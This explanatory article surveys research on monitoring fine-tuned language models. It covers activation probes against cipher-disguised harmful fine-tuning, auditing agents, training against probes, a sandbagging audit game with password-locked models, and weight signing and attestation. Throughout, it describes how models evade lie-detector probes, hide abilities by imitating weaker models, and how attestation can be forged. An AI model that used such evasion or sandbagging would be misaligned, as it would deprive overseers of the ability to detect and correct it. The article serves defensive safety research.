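A company that fine-tunes models for its customers is well placed to monitor them. It has the original model, the customer's training data and the altered model. The altered model runs on the company's own servers, so the company can read its activations at every request. Microsoft's serverless service, for example, doesn't let customers download the models they fine-tune. According to *Surgery* (2026), a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, this arrangement makes the provider fully responsible for the model's safety.

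A provider can screen the training data, but a customer can disguise harmful examples so that neither human reviewers nor content filters recognise them. Harmless data can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and a filter for harmful examples wouldn't catch it. The harm in a disguised request may still be readable in the fine-tuned model's activations, because the model has to interpret the request in order to answer it.

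### A probe trained on several fine-tunes

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tested this idea on versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Its benchmark, CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness), has seven harmful fine-tunes, each of which taught the model to answer harmful requests disguised in a different way. It also has harmless fine-tunes for tasks such as general chat, predicting what proteins do and imitating a stronger model.

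A provider could fit a probe to the original model and apply it frozen to every customer's version. Youstra's team instead trained one linear probe on pooled activations from eight fine-tunes, four harmless and four harmful. In effect, it chose *w* and *b* to minimise

Σₘ Σᵢ loss(*y*ᵢ, *w*·*h*ₘ(*x*ᵢ) + *b*)

where *m* runs over the fine-tuned models, *h*ₘ(*x*ᵢ) is model *m*'s activation at the last token of text *x*ᵢ, and *y*ᵢ is the label. A direction that separates harmful from harmless text in only one of the models incurs penalties from the others. The probe reads layer 32, which scored slightly better than the other middle layers.

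The team then tested the probe on fine-tunes that were not used to train it. Of the three harmful ones, two used new variants of familiar disguises, and the third used a disguise from an unfamiliar family. For comparison, the team also tested OpenAI's moderation tool, a 2024 Claude Sonnet model, and the fine-tuned model's own judgement of each input. The team prompted both language models to look for disguised messages and gave them examples.

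| Monitor | Accuracy, harmless fine-tunes | Accuracy, four familiar disguises | New variant 1 | New variant 2 | New family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probe | 0.996–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Separate frontier model | 0.830–0.997 | 0.458–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| Self-assessment | 0.860–0.999 | 0.874–0.999 | 0.997 | 0.885 | 0.997 |
| Moderation tool | 0.659–0.998 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

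The moderation tool missed almost all disguised harmful requests. The separate model did better than the probe on two of the three new disguises, but it missed 19% of harmful requests in the third and 54% in one of the familiar ones. A provider can't know which disguise a customer will choose, so the worst result matters most, and the probe's worst result was much better. Self-assessment also did fairly well, but it is hard to trust because the model doing the judging was trained on the customer's data.

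Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against customers who adapt to it, which is the main limit of these results. The disguises hid harm from people and text filters, but nobody designed them to hide it from a probe. A customer who knows that the provider reads activations has a reason to try, so the accuracy in the table may not hold for long once a provider starts using such a probe.

It is also unclear to what extent the probe was detecting harm. In the harmful fine-tunes, every test prompt was both disguised and harmful, because the team did not define harmless use of those models. A probe could score well there by flagging all disguised text, harmful or not. A provider might accept that, since few honest customers would need disguised text, but it would mean the probe had detected the disguise rather than the harmful content.

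Disguises are also likely to improve. The team dropped two that were more secure because the 70B model couldn't produce harmful answers in them, and found that larger models reason better in disguised text than smaller ones. More capable models may therefore be able to use disguises that the benchmark lacks.

### Why pooling mattered

When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe on plain text alone, it generalised poorly to unfamiliar disguises. Adding one family of disguises to the training data sharply improved generalisation, and each additional family brought a further small improvement.

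A likely reason is that a probe trained only on plain text can rely on alarming words, the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found on unaltered models. Disguised requests may not contain such words, so once the training set includes them, the shortcut causes errors that increase the training loss. The optimiser then shifts weight to activations that track what is being requested.

Each new disguise came with its own fine-tuned model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of texts or the variety of models made the difference. Later work suggests a probe may not need examples from fine-tuned models. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) took probes from original models, applied them unchanged to models that had learned to use disguises through adversarial fine-tuning, and reported an AUC of about 0.989.

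This seems to contradict the poor result for plain-text training, but differences between the two studies could explain it. The main training set that He's team used for biological threats consisted of attacks that already obscured their content, so probes trained on it would have seen more than plain text. The AUC also doesn't show whether the probes' old thresholds still worked.

He and colleagues also worked on reducing false alarms, a serious problem for specialist customers. A biotechnology company's requests may contain many terms that also appear in requests for weapons, and a few high-scoring tokens could set off earlier probes. The new probe takes the same 16-token averages as Anthropic's earlier one, then averages the eight highest, so one suspicious phrase counts for less. At a false positive rate of 1%, this improved the true positive rate by 35.55% over strong earlier probes.

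A provider could instead refit the probe for each customer, as *NeuroFilter* (2026) recommends after finding that probes on most layers lost accuracy on a fine-tuned model. Refitting takes little compute and should correct accidental drift. It helps less against disguises, because the provider doesn't know which disguise a customer has taught the model and so can't train the probe on examples of it. The provider can prepare for unknown attacks by training the probe on a pool of known ones.

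Monitoring looks more promising when customers are honest. A monitor is most useful when the model refuses less but a probe can still recognise the requests it should refuse, and *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this case.

### A hundred readable directions

Youstra and colleagues also asked whether harm is readable along only one direction. They fitted a probe, removed from every activation the part that lay along the probe's direction, and fitted another probe to what was left. If *ŵ* is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, each round replaces *x* with

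*x* − (*x*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*

They repeated this 500 times. The AUC stayed close to perfect for about the first 100 directions and above chance until about the 300th. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, so 100 directions cover a little over 1% of the space.

The team concluded that harm occupies a subspace rather than a single direction, and that any one probe may miss harm that appears along other directions. Pushing the model's activations along some of these directions also changed its answer to a harmful test request, which suggests that at least some of the directions affect behaviour.

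A single difference between harmful and harmless text can support many successive probes, so the model need not represent harm in 100 separate ways. Suppose the average harmful activation differs from the average harmless one by (1, 0), and the fitted probe has *w* = (2, −1). Removing the component along *w* leaves the averages about 0.45 apart along the perpendicular direction, (1, 2), and a new probe can use that difference. In general, the fraction of the difference that remains is sin θ, where θ is the angle between *w* and the line joining the two averages. Fitted probes can lie at a large angle to that line because they also take account of how activations vary within each class. At 80 degrees, 98% of the difference would remain after the first removal.

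The test data may also have inflated the count. Disguised text differs from ordinary text in many ways unrelated to harm, and a later probe can detect any of these differences.

A linear probe reads only one direction, however many others carry the same information, so redundancy in the model does not by itself make the monitor robust. The finding suggests that a provider whose probe has failed can often fit a new one, or could run several at once. But several probes trained on the same examples might all miss the same unfamiliar attack, and the team did not test whether using more probes would make evasion harder.

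### Auditing a model before release

A provider can also examine a fine-tuned model once, before the customer starts using it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent to do this. The agent chose its own steps and could inspect the training data and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

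The agent audited eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models, each 20 times with each set of tools. The tools included a standard test of 330 harmful requests and a version of that test that the agent could tailor to what it found in the data. The table gives the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates on the harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Detected at 0% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
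|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Data and questions, with ten audits reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

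The standard test did badly because many of the altered models behaved well until someone questioned them in the way their training data had prepared them for. An agent that has seen the data can work out what to ask. It even learned disguises from a few examples, which was difficult for earlier models. The 2024 model in Youstra's comparison is therefore probably a poor guide to how well current models would do as text monitors.

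The detection rates are uncertain because there were so few harmless models. With 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm, which is why the result with all tools could jump from 6.2% to 56.2% between the first two columns. The 100 audits covered only five models, so they were not independent, and even 100 independent audits with no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

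Taken at face value, the best result at a 1% false positive rate would still cause trouble for a large service. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were harmful, the agent would catch five or six of them and wrongly flag about 100 honest customers. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often evade the agent. It did worst on an attack whose training data contained nothing visibly harmful.

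Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can weaken safeguards too. A provider might want to know about such models even if the customer meant no harm, though blocking them would be harsh.

A provider could afford ten audits and a review for each fine-tuning job. An audit with the data and questions took about 24 steps and cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average.

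#### Audits that look inside the model

The agents did not read activations, but Egler and colleagues expect that probes and internal comparisons of the two models would help. Parekh (2026) tried such a comparison in *CANARY*. The method runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and uses a sparse autoencoder to filter out changes in style. The risk score is the squared length of the remaining difference.

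In tests on a Qwen model with half a billion weights, this score perfectly separated models fine-tuned on clean data from those whose data contained 1% harmful medical advice (AUC 1.000). The models gave harmful answers only when that share reached 7.5%, even with a technique that exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning.

These are very small models, and the method was less sensitive on some of them. Parekh estimates that the smallest share of harmful data it could detect was about 0.3% for the Qwen model and about 4.5% for a model with 1.7 billion weights. The method also needs a model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison. Parekh's clean and contaminated data came from the same subject, but a provider may have no comparable clean data for a customer whose data is unusual.

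*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the auditor attaches a trained add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. In tests on nine models that answered harmful requests in disguise, the method identified the hidden behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once in seven of the models. This figure isn't comparable with the 56.2% for auditing agents because an attempt counted as a success if any of five guesses was right, and the figure doesn't include a false alarm rate.

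### What providers say they do

The checks large providers describe publicly examine text rather than activations. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as violence and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a screen of the training data, followed by simulated conversations with the finished model. Customers can't change the thresholds. Neither document mentions activation monitoring, though a provider might prefer not to advertise it.

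Egler's results suggest that standard tests of this kind miss many deliberate attacks. The tests can also block honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model trained on a dataset for planning data analysis had failed the safety tests, although a model trained with the same data and settings had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

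Reading activations on every request is technically practical. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe built into the software that runs a model called Beam, which slows the model only slightly. With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages. That result is for Beam itself, so a provider would still have to test the probe on customers' fine-tuned versions. A Google employee has released an open-source scanner that looks for altered safety training in a model's activations. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents it as a reference implementation for Google's service for running software on clusters of machines.

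OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to shut down with the original models on 14 January. Some customers may move to open-weight models, which they can run without an outside monitor.

Others may choose services that give them more control over training. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, lets customers of its Tinker service supply their own data, loss functions and training loops while the company keeps the weights. It argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that this is safer than releasing weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. But a customer who chooses the loss function has more influence over a model's activations than one who only uploads examples.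 Youstra's tests covered customers who supply data and adjust settings such as the learning rate, so they provide little evidence of how well a probe would work on a service like Tinker.

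## What do tests on deliberately changed models show?

In laboratory tests, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani trained models so that probes missed what they were built to detect. Refitting the probes on ordinary text restored only part of the detection (*LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, 2026).

Developers also change weights on purpose to improve a model's answers. If a probe can recognise toxic or dishonest answers, they can use its score to guide the training. This might improve the answers, or it might only lower the scores and leave the developer with a monitor that no longer works. The second outcome would be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

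### Training on a probe's score

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this on a version of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, that had no safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from online discussions, and a probe scored each reply for toxicity. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred reply more likely relative to a rejected one. They used the reply with the lowest toxicity score as the preferred reply and the one with the highest as the rejected reply. In a second version of the experiment, a classifier that reads only text scored the replies, and in a third, they averaged the scores of ten probes.

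Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic. The table shows the results after training. Held-out probes are older probes that were not used in the training, and new probes are ones the pair fitted to the trained model.

| Who scored the replies | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
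| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The text classifier reduced toxicity most, but this is weak evidence that it works best. The test had 100 prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is only three replies, and the same classifier was used to measure toxicity.

Surprisingly, probes stayed more accurate when the training used probe scores than when it used the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell the preferred reply from the rejected one preserves the features the probe uses. Noise could also explain part of the difference, since they ran each version once. In the first row, the new probes did worse than the held-out ones. That would be odd if they had plenty of data, but so few toxic replies were left that they may have had too little to learn from.

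In another experiment, the probe had a more direct influence on the weights. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's estimate to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = text-prediction loss + λ*p*

Here *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity, and λ sets its weight. Ordinary fine-tuning on these comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%, a small benefit. After fine-tuning with the penalty, the probe used for the penalty had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. A new probe reached 0.973, so toxicity was still linearly readable in a slightly different direction, much as it is after most harmless updates.

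The pair conclude that a developer who can refit a probe has little need for several probes. The penalty experiment supports this, but the DPO experiment does not, because new probes reached only 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 after training with ten. Repeated runs would be needed to settle the matter. The study also cannot show whether training removed the toxic processing or only kept it out of the replies.

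#### Refitting the probe during training

Whether the probe stays fixed during training seems to matter a lot. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to train two models to be less harmful: a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests and an early Mistral 7B assistant. With a frozen probe, the activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's threshold, but the answers stayed harmful. When the team kept updating the probe on the changing model's activations, harmful answers became much less common, and the selected models kept at least 95% of their original performance on standard tests.

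Somewhat unexpectedly for safety training, the retrained models rarely refused harmful requests and often reinterpreted them as harmless ones. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The same approach made a 14-billion-weight Qwen model more honest. In both settings, a new probe fitted to the trained model was about as accurate as one fitted to the original model. Monitoring can therefore continue after this kind of training, but the developer should expect to replace the probe.

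A developer can also read the score from an untouched copy of the original model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards* at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. They rewarded Gemma 3 12B for retracting or correcting its false claims. The probes read the original model's activations, so changes to the trained weights could not alter the score of a given text, and the trained model could score better only by writing something different.

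The whole system produced 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those percentage points came from changes to the model itself. The rest came from a monitor that caught doubtful claims and had the model correct them as it wrote. After training, the reward probes chose good corrections about equally well using the trained model's activations or the original's. Prasad and colleagues warn that longer training might change this.

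### When does a lie detector make a model honest?

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a case in which training rewards dishonesty. Companies often train models on human reviewers' preferences, and a hurried reviewer may prefer a plausible lie to an awkward truth. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately. The assistant, whose instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, can admit this or deny it.

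The proposed remedy is to send suspicious answers to a better, more expensive reviewer. A linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B flags these answers. Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers by giving a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

Suppose the probe catches a share *t* of all lies. A model that told lies without regard to the probe would earn on average

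2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

per lie. This is more than the reward for the truth only if *t* is below one third. But when the pair used a form of reinforcement learning that tries several answers to each question and reinforces the best ones, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers even when the probe caught up to about 70% of ordinary lies. Training had evidently found the kinds of lie that the probe tends to miss.

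Three things made honesty more likely:

- A more sensitive detector. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. With one that caught 57%, 93% were.
- Less exploration. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, so it has less chance to discover what the probe misses. It kept lies below 25% at realistic detection rates.
- A stronger penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers.

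The probe always used the original model's activations, so the trained model escaped detection through what it wrote rather than through a change in how it represented a given text. This failure is closer to the errors that probes make on unchanged models than to representational drift. Many of the successful lies also scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

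Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on Llama models with up to 405 billion weights. With a probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's answers and 14% of the largest model's. Fitting a new probe to the trained models' own activations barely changed these rates. The trend is encouraging, but the team ran the largest model only once, and 14% is still high.

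False alarms are a bigger limitation of the method. Probes worked best when their training data resembled the answers they were tested on. When the team trained probes on a different dataset and set them to catch 90% of lies, the probes for the Qwen models flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. On Llama 8B, a probe trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful ones at the highest detection rates.

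Cundy and Gleave also advise developers to keep a second monitor out of training and use it to check whether the model has adapted to the first. An outside auditor cannot easily tell whether a developer has done so.

### A blind audit of five models

The closest test of the auditor's position so far is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they performed below their ability on tests. A blue team of auditors received the weights and test results and had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

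Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that hides its ability to break into computers, for example, might go into use with too little protection.

The red team trained its two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, to perform badly unless the input contained a password. The password let the referee confirm that the models could still perform well. The three other models were benign, but two had odd behaviors that the red team hoped would mislead the auditors.

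In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After 160 hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
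| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Even these scores are a little generous, because in the first phase they suspected Oak most strongly on a reasoning test where it was not sandbagging. In the second phase they changed their minds about Oak and got it wrong. To win, they had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%. This probably encouraged exaggeration, so the percentages are better read as verdicts than as careful estimates.

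Reading transcripts did not expose Cedar because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, so it made the ordinary mistakes of a less capable model. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only one of the five models that should be deployed. Harmless oddities also raised suspicion. An AI agent helping with the reading treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as suspiciously close to half. Yew looked suspicious because it repeated commands that had already failed, and the auditors expected better from a model of its apparent size, but it was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

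#### Why the auditors did not trust their probes

The auditors got a better answer on Cedar from the probes than from the transcripts. They asked each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, and fitted a linear probe to tell the two apart. They fitted these probes directly to the suspect models, so outdated probes were not the problem.

Cedar's deception scores on many of the tests were clearly higher than its scores on ordinary conversations and higher than those of a reference model that the auditors knew to be benign. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. When Taylor and colleagues later unlocked Cedar with its password, the scores fell, as they should if the probe was responding to the sandbagging.

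But the auditors gave the probes little weight in their verdicts, for several reasons.

- They could not be sure what the probes measured. They checked the probes on new examples and by telling models to underperform, but still doubted that the probes had found deception.
- The odd habits set off false alarms. Double negatives and repeated answer options raised the scores of Baobab and Oak, and the auditors had no clean way to subtract the effect.
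- The baseline was unreliable. Maple looked deceptive next to a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.
- One probe simply failed. Oak's scores did not rise when the auditors told it to underperform, so they rightly ignored them.

Some evidence was also hard to interpret. Cedar's deception scores in noughts and crosses tended to be higher when it played well than when it blundered.

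The baseline problem arises because a probe needs examples of honest behaviour for comparison, and no auditor of an altered model can be certain that the model is behaving honestly on them. The model is more likely to be honest on very simple examples, but these resemble the real tests less.

Later work justifies some of the auditors' caution. Their probes followed a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found an error in how the published code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. They also trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to lie about a hidden behaviour, such as sandbagging on mathematics questions in English. The same kind of probe did little better than guessing on these models, although it worked fairly well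 when the original models were simply told to lie. A new probe that uses a follow-up question about lying had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

A language model that read the lying models' written reasoning did best, scoring 0.82. The comparison favours this method because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose hidden beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

Models like Cedar and Oak may also not be lying in the sense a lie detector needs, which is saying something they believe is false. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might have learned the phrase as a reflex. Cooney's team examined seven families of earlier test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Cedar and Oak learned to imitate a weaker model, which could also be a reflex. If so, Oak's uninformative probe is weak evidence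 of how probes would do on a model that knows it is underperforming.

#### How hard was the test?

The rules barred the red team from training its models against detectors that read activations, because Taylor and colleagues wanted to represent a developer that keeps such detectors out of training. The red team could still teach its models habits that it expected to confuse a probe, and these caused false alarms. The game is therefore not a worst case for probes, and their success on Cedar does not show that they would catch a model whose developer had trained it against them.

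In other ways the rules made the auditors' work harder than it might be in practice. They could not try to identify the original model behind each suspect or compare the suspects with one another, whereas a provider checking a customer's fine-tune has the original and can compare the two directly. The time limit also kept the auditors from running some experiments that would have helped.

The study is too small to establish a detection rate, because it covered only ten models, including those in a practice round, and a single auditing effort. In the practice round, which used simpler models and 40 person-hours, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models and had no false positives. The difference between the rounds still suggests that detection depends heavily on how hard the opposing team tries to hide the sandbagging.

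After the game, the researchers tried further methods, this time knowing which models were sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes improved a sandbagger's performance, but it improved other models' too. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some suspicious features in Cedar and Oak. But the original Llama model was not sandbagging, and its most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for a warning sign.

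### Why one correct answer restored the hidden ability

The most effective method in the second phase was to train a suspect model on a single correct solution. For each test they tried, the auditors chose a problem that the suspect found difficult and that Claude Opus 4 had solved. They fine-tuned the suspect repeatedly on the transcript of that solution and kept the version that improved most. On every test where Cedar was sandbagging, this raised its performance above the level it reached with the password.

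One transcript is far too little to teach a model science or programming, but a sandbagging model already has these abilities, so training only has to change when it uses them. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied this in more detail with eleven password-locked models in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. As they changed one coordinate of the activations, accuracy stayed low until the coordinate passed a threshold near its value in honest answers, then recovered. Changing the coordinate restored 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning.

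However, the direction that opened the gate differed depending on whether the sandbagging came from prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A probe fitted to one kind of sandbagging might therefore miss another.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a single demonstration often recovered most of a model's hidden performance on tasks with long answers, but that multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning needed a few hundred. Demonstrations that were often wrong worked less well, however many there were. Fine-tuning on correct answers is still the most widely adopted way to recover hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

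Restoring an ability does not prove that a model was hiding it, because honest models can improve too. After training on one transcript, Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science test, and the benign reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, but the opponent always made the same moves, so a model could win by copying the game in the transcript. Keeping the best of many trained versions also tends to exaggerate every model's gains, since some versions score well by luck.

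The size of the gain was not a reliable guide either. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one hacking challenge, and its score on such challenges rose by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13 points, so part of the gain from training must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging.

That experiment would probably have revealed Oak's sandbagging, but the auditors had no time to set up training for tasks that involve tools. They trained Oak on other tests and saw no improvement in hacking, which helped persuade them that it was benign. The same method had worked on Cedar, where training on a science question raised the hacking score by 17 points. Oak sandbagged more narrowly than Cedar, so an auditor who suspects narrow sandbagging has to train the model on the task in question.

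Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging before they measure dangerous abilities. Developers who only need to know what a model can do then don't have to determine whether it was holding back. Detecting sandbagging is still useful, because a model that deliberately hid its abilities would call for a different response than one that hadn't been tested properly.

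The approach also needs correct demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock. A model that underperformed strategically might perform well whenever it detected that it was being trained, and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

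## Which safeguards help when weights may have been changed?

The auditors in the sandbagging game had to infer from a model's answers and activations whether somebody had tampered with it. A company that has kept a record of its approved model can first check whether the files on its server are still the ones it approved. This is easier because it requires no probe and no theory of what an attacker might have changed.

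### Signing the weights and the monitor

The check relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number (256 bits for the common SHA-256). Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The developer computes the hash of every approved file and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list came from the developer, recompute the hashes and see whether any file has changed.

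*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. One signature covers a whole release, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. This helps because a changed configuration or tokenizer can alter a model's activations even if the weights stay the same. NVIDIA says it signs each model version in this format, and IBM publishes instructions for checking the signatures on its Granite models.

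The format's description doesn't mention probes, but a developer could list the probe's coefficients, layer and threshold alongside the weights they were fitted to. Anyone who loaded a fine-tuned or quantised model with the old probe would then get an error instead of running an outdated monitor. Legitimate updates would cause the same error, so the developer would have to sign each new combination and could retest the probe before signing.

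A valid signature shows only that the files have not changed since somebody signed them, so the red team in the sandbagging game could have signed Cedar and Oak. A hash also doesn't show how serious a change is, since harmless rounding and deliberate tampering both produce a mismatch. Signing is therefore most useful to a server owner worried about an intruder, or to a company that downloads a model from an unfamiliar source. It doesn't prevent a thief from altering and running stolen weights, because the thief has no reason to check the signature.

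### Attestation on somebody else's server

A dishonest server owner could check the approved files and then load different ones. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of the program's code, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that the owner is not supposed to have access to.

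Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explain how a developer can use this to control a model on machines it doesn't own. In outline:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the server and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service.
2. A loading program starts in the protected area, and the hardware signs its measurement.
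3. The program sends this evidence to the key service, which compares it with a list of approved measurements.
4. If they match, the service sends the key into the protected area.
5. The program decrypts the weights there and begins to answer requests.

The measurement covers the program, but not necessarily the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loader that can run many models, so the loader must also check the signature on the weights. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, similarly distinguishes proving which code is running from proving which model produced an output.

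A developer could build its monitor, such as a probe, into the measured program. An operator who removed the probe would change the measurement and so never receive the key. The developer would then have a monitor running on another party's hardware, which it otherwise lacks. In NVIDIA's published reference design, the developer sees neither the inputs nor the outputs, so the probe would have to act inside the protected area, for example by withholding an answer. None of these documents describes such a probe.

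In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues built the equivalent for text. Their program passes an AI agent's inputs and outputs through a published safety classifier, then has the hardware sign the program's measurement together with a hash of the request and the answer. A user can then check that the named classifier ran and that nobody edited the answer afterwards. The team altered the classifier's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the check detected every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the result mainly shows that the team implemented them correctly.

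The protected version of Jin's system took 25–38% longer to run the classifiers and write answers. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a smaller slowdown, about 1–8%, for a large Qwen model running entirely on protected processors. Jin's system ran its language model outside the protected hardware, behind an ordinary API. That setup works for a text classifier but not for a probe that needs the model's activations.

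Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as evidence of safety. One of the classifiers they certified, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe cases. The classifier's code must also be public so that users know which measurement to expect, but this lets a dishonest developer study it for weaknesses.

#### If the server's owner is the adversary

The owner physically possesses the machine, and current products offer limited protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that researchers with physical access had compromised encrypted data in server memory. AMD plans no fix, because its protected virtual machines are not meant to withstand physical attacks. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also excludes physical attacks, along with side-channel leaks (such as timing) and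 a compromised administrator of the key service. Yet RAND's two highest security levels for weights call for hardware that resists physical attack, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

Some attacks don't require opening the machine. Tom's Hardware reports a flaw that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory on AMD systems and forge attestation reports. Given a forged report, the key service would release the key to a program the developer never approved. Once the machine's owner has the decrypted weights, the situation is the same as after any other theft, and fixing the hardware later cannot undo it.

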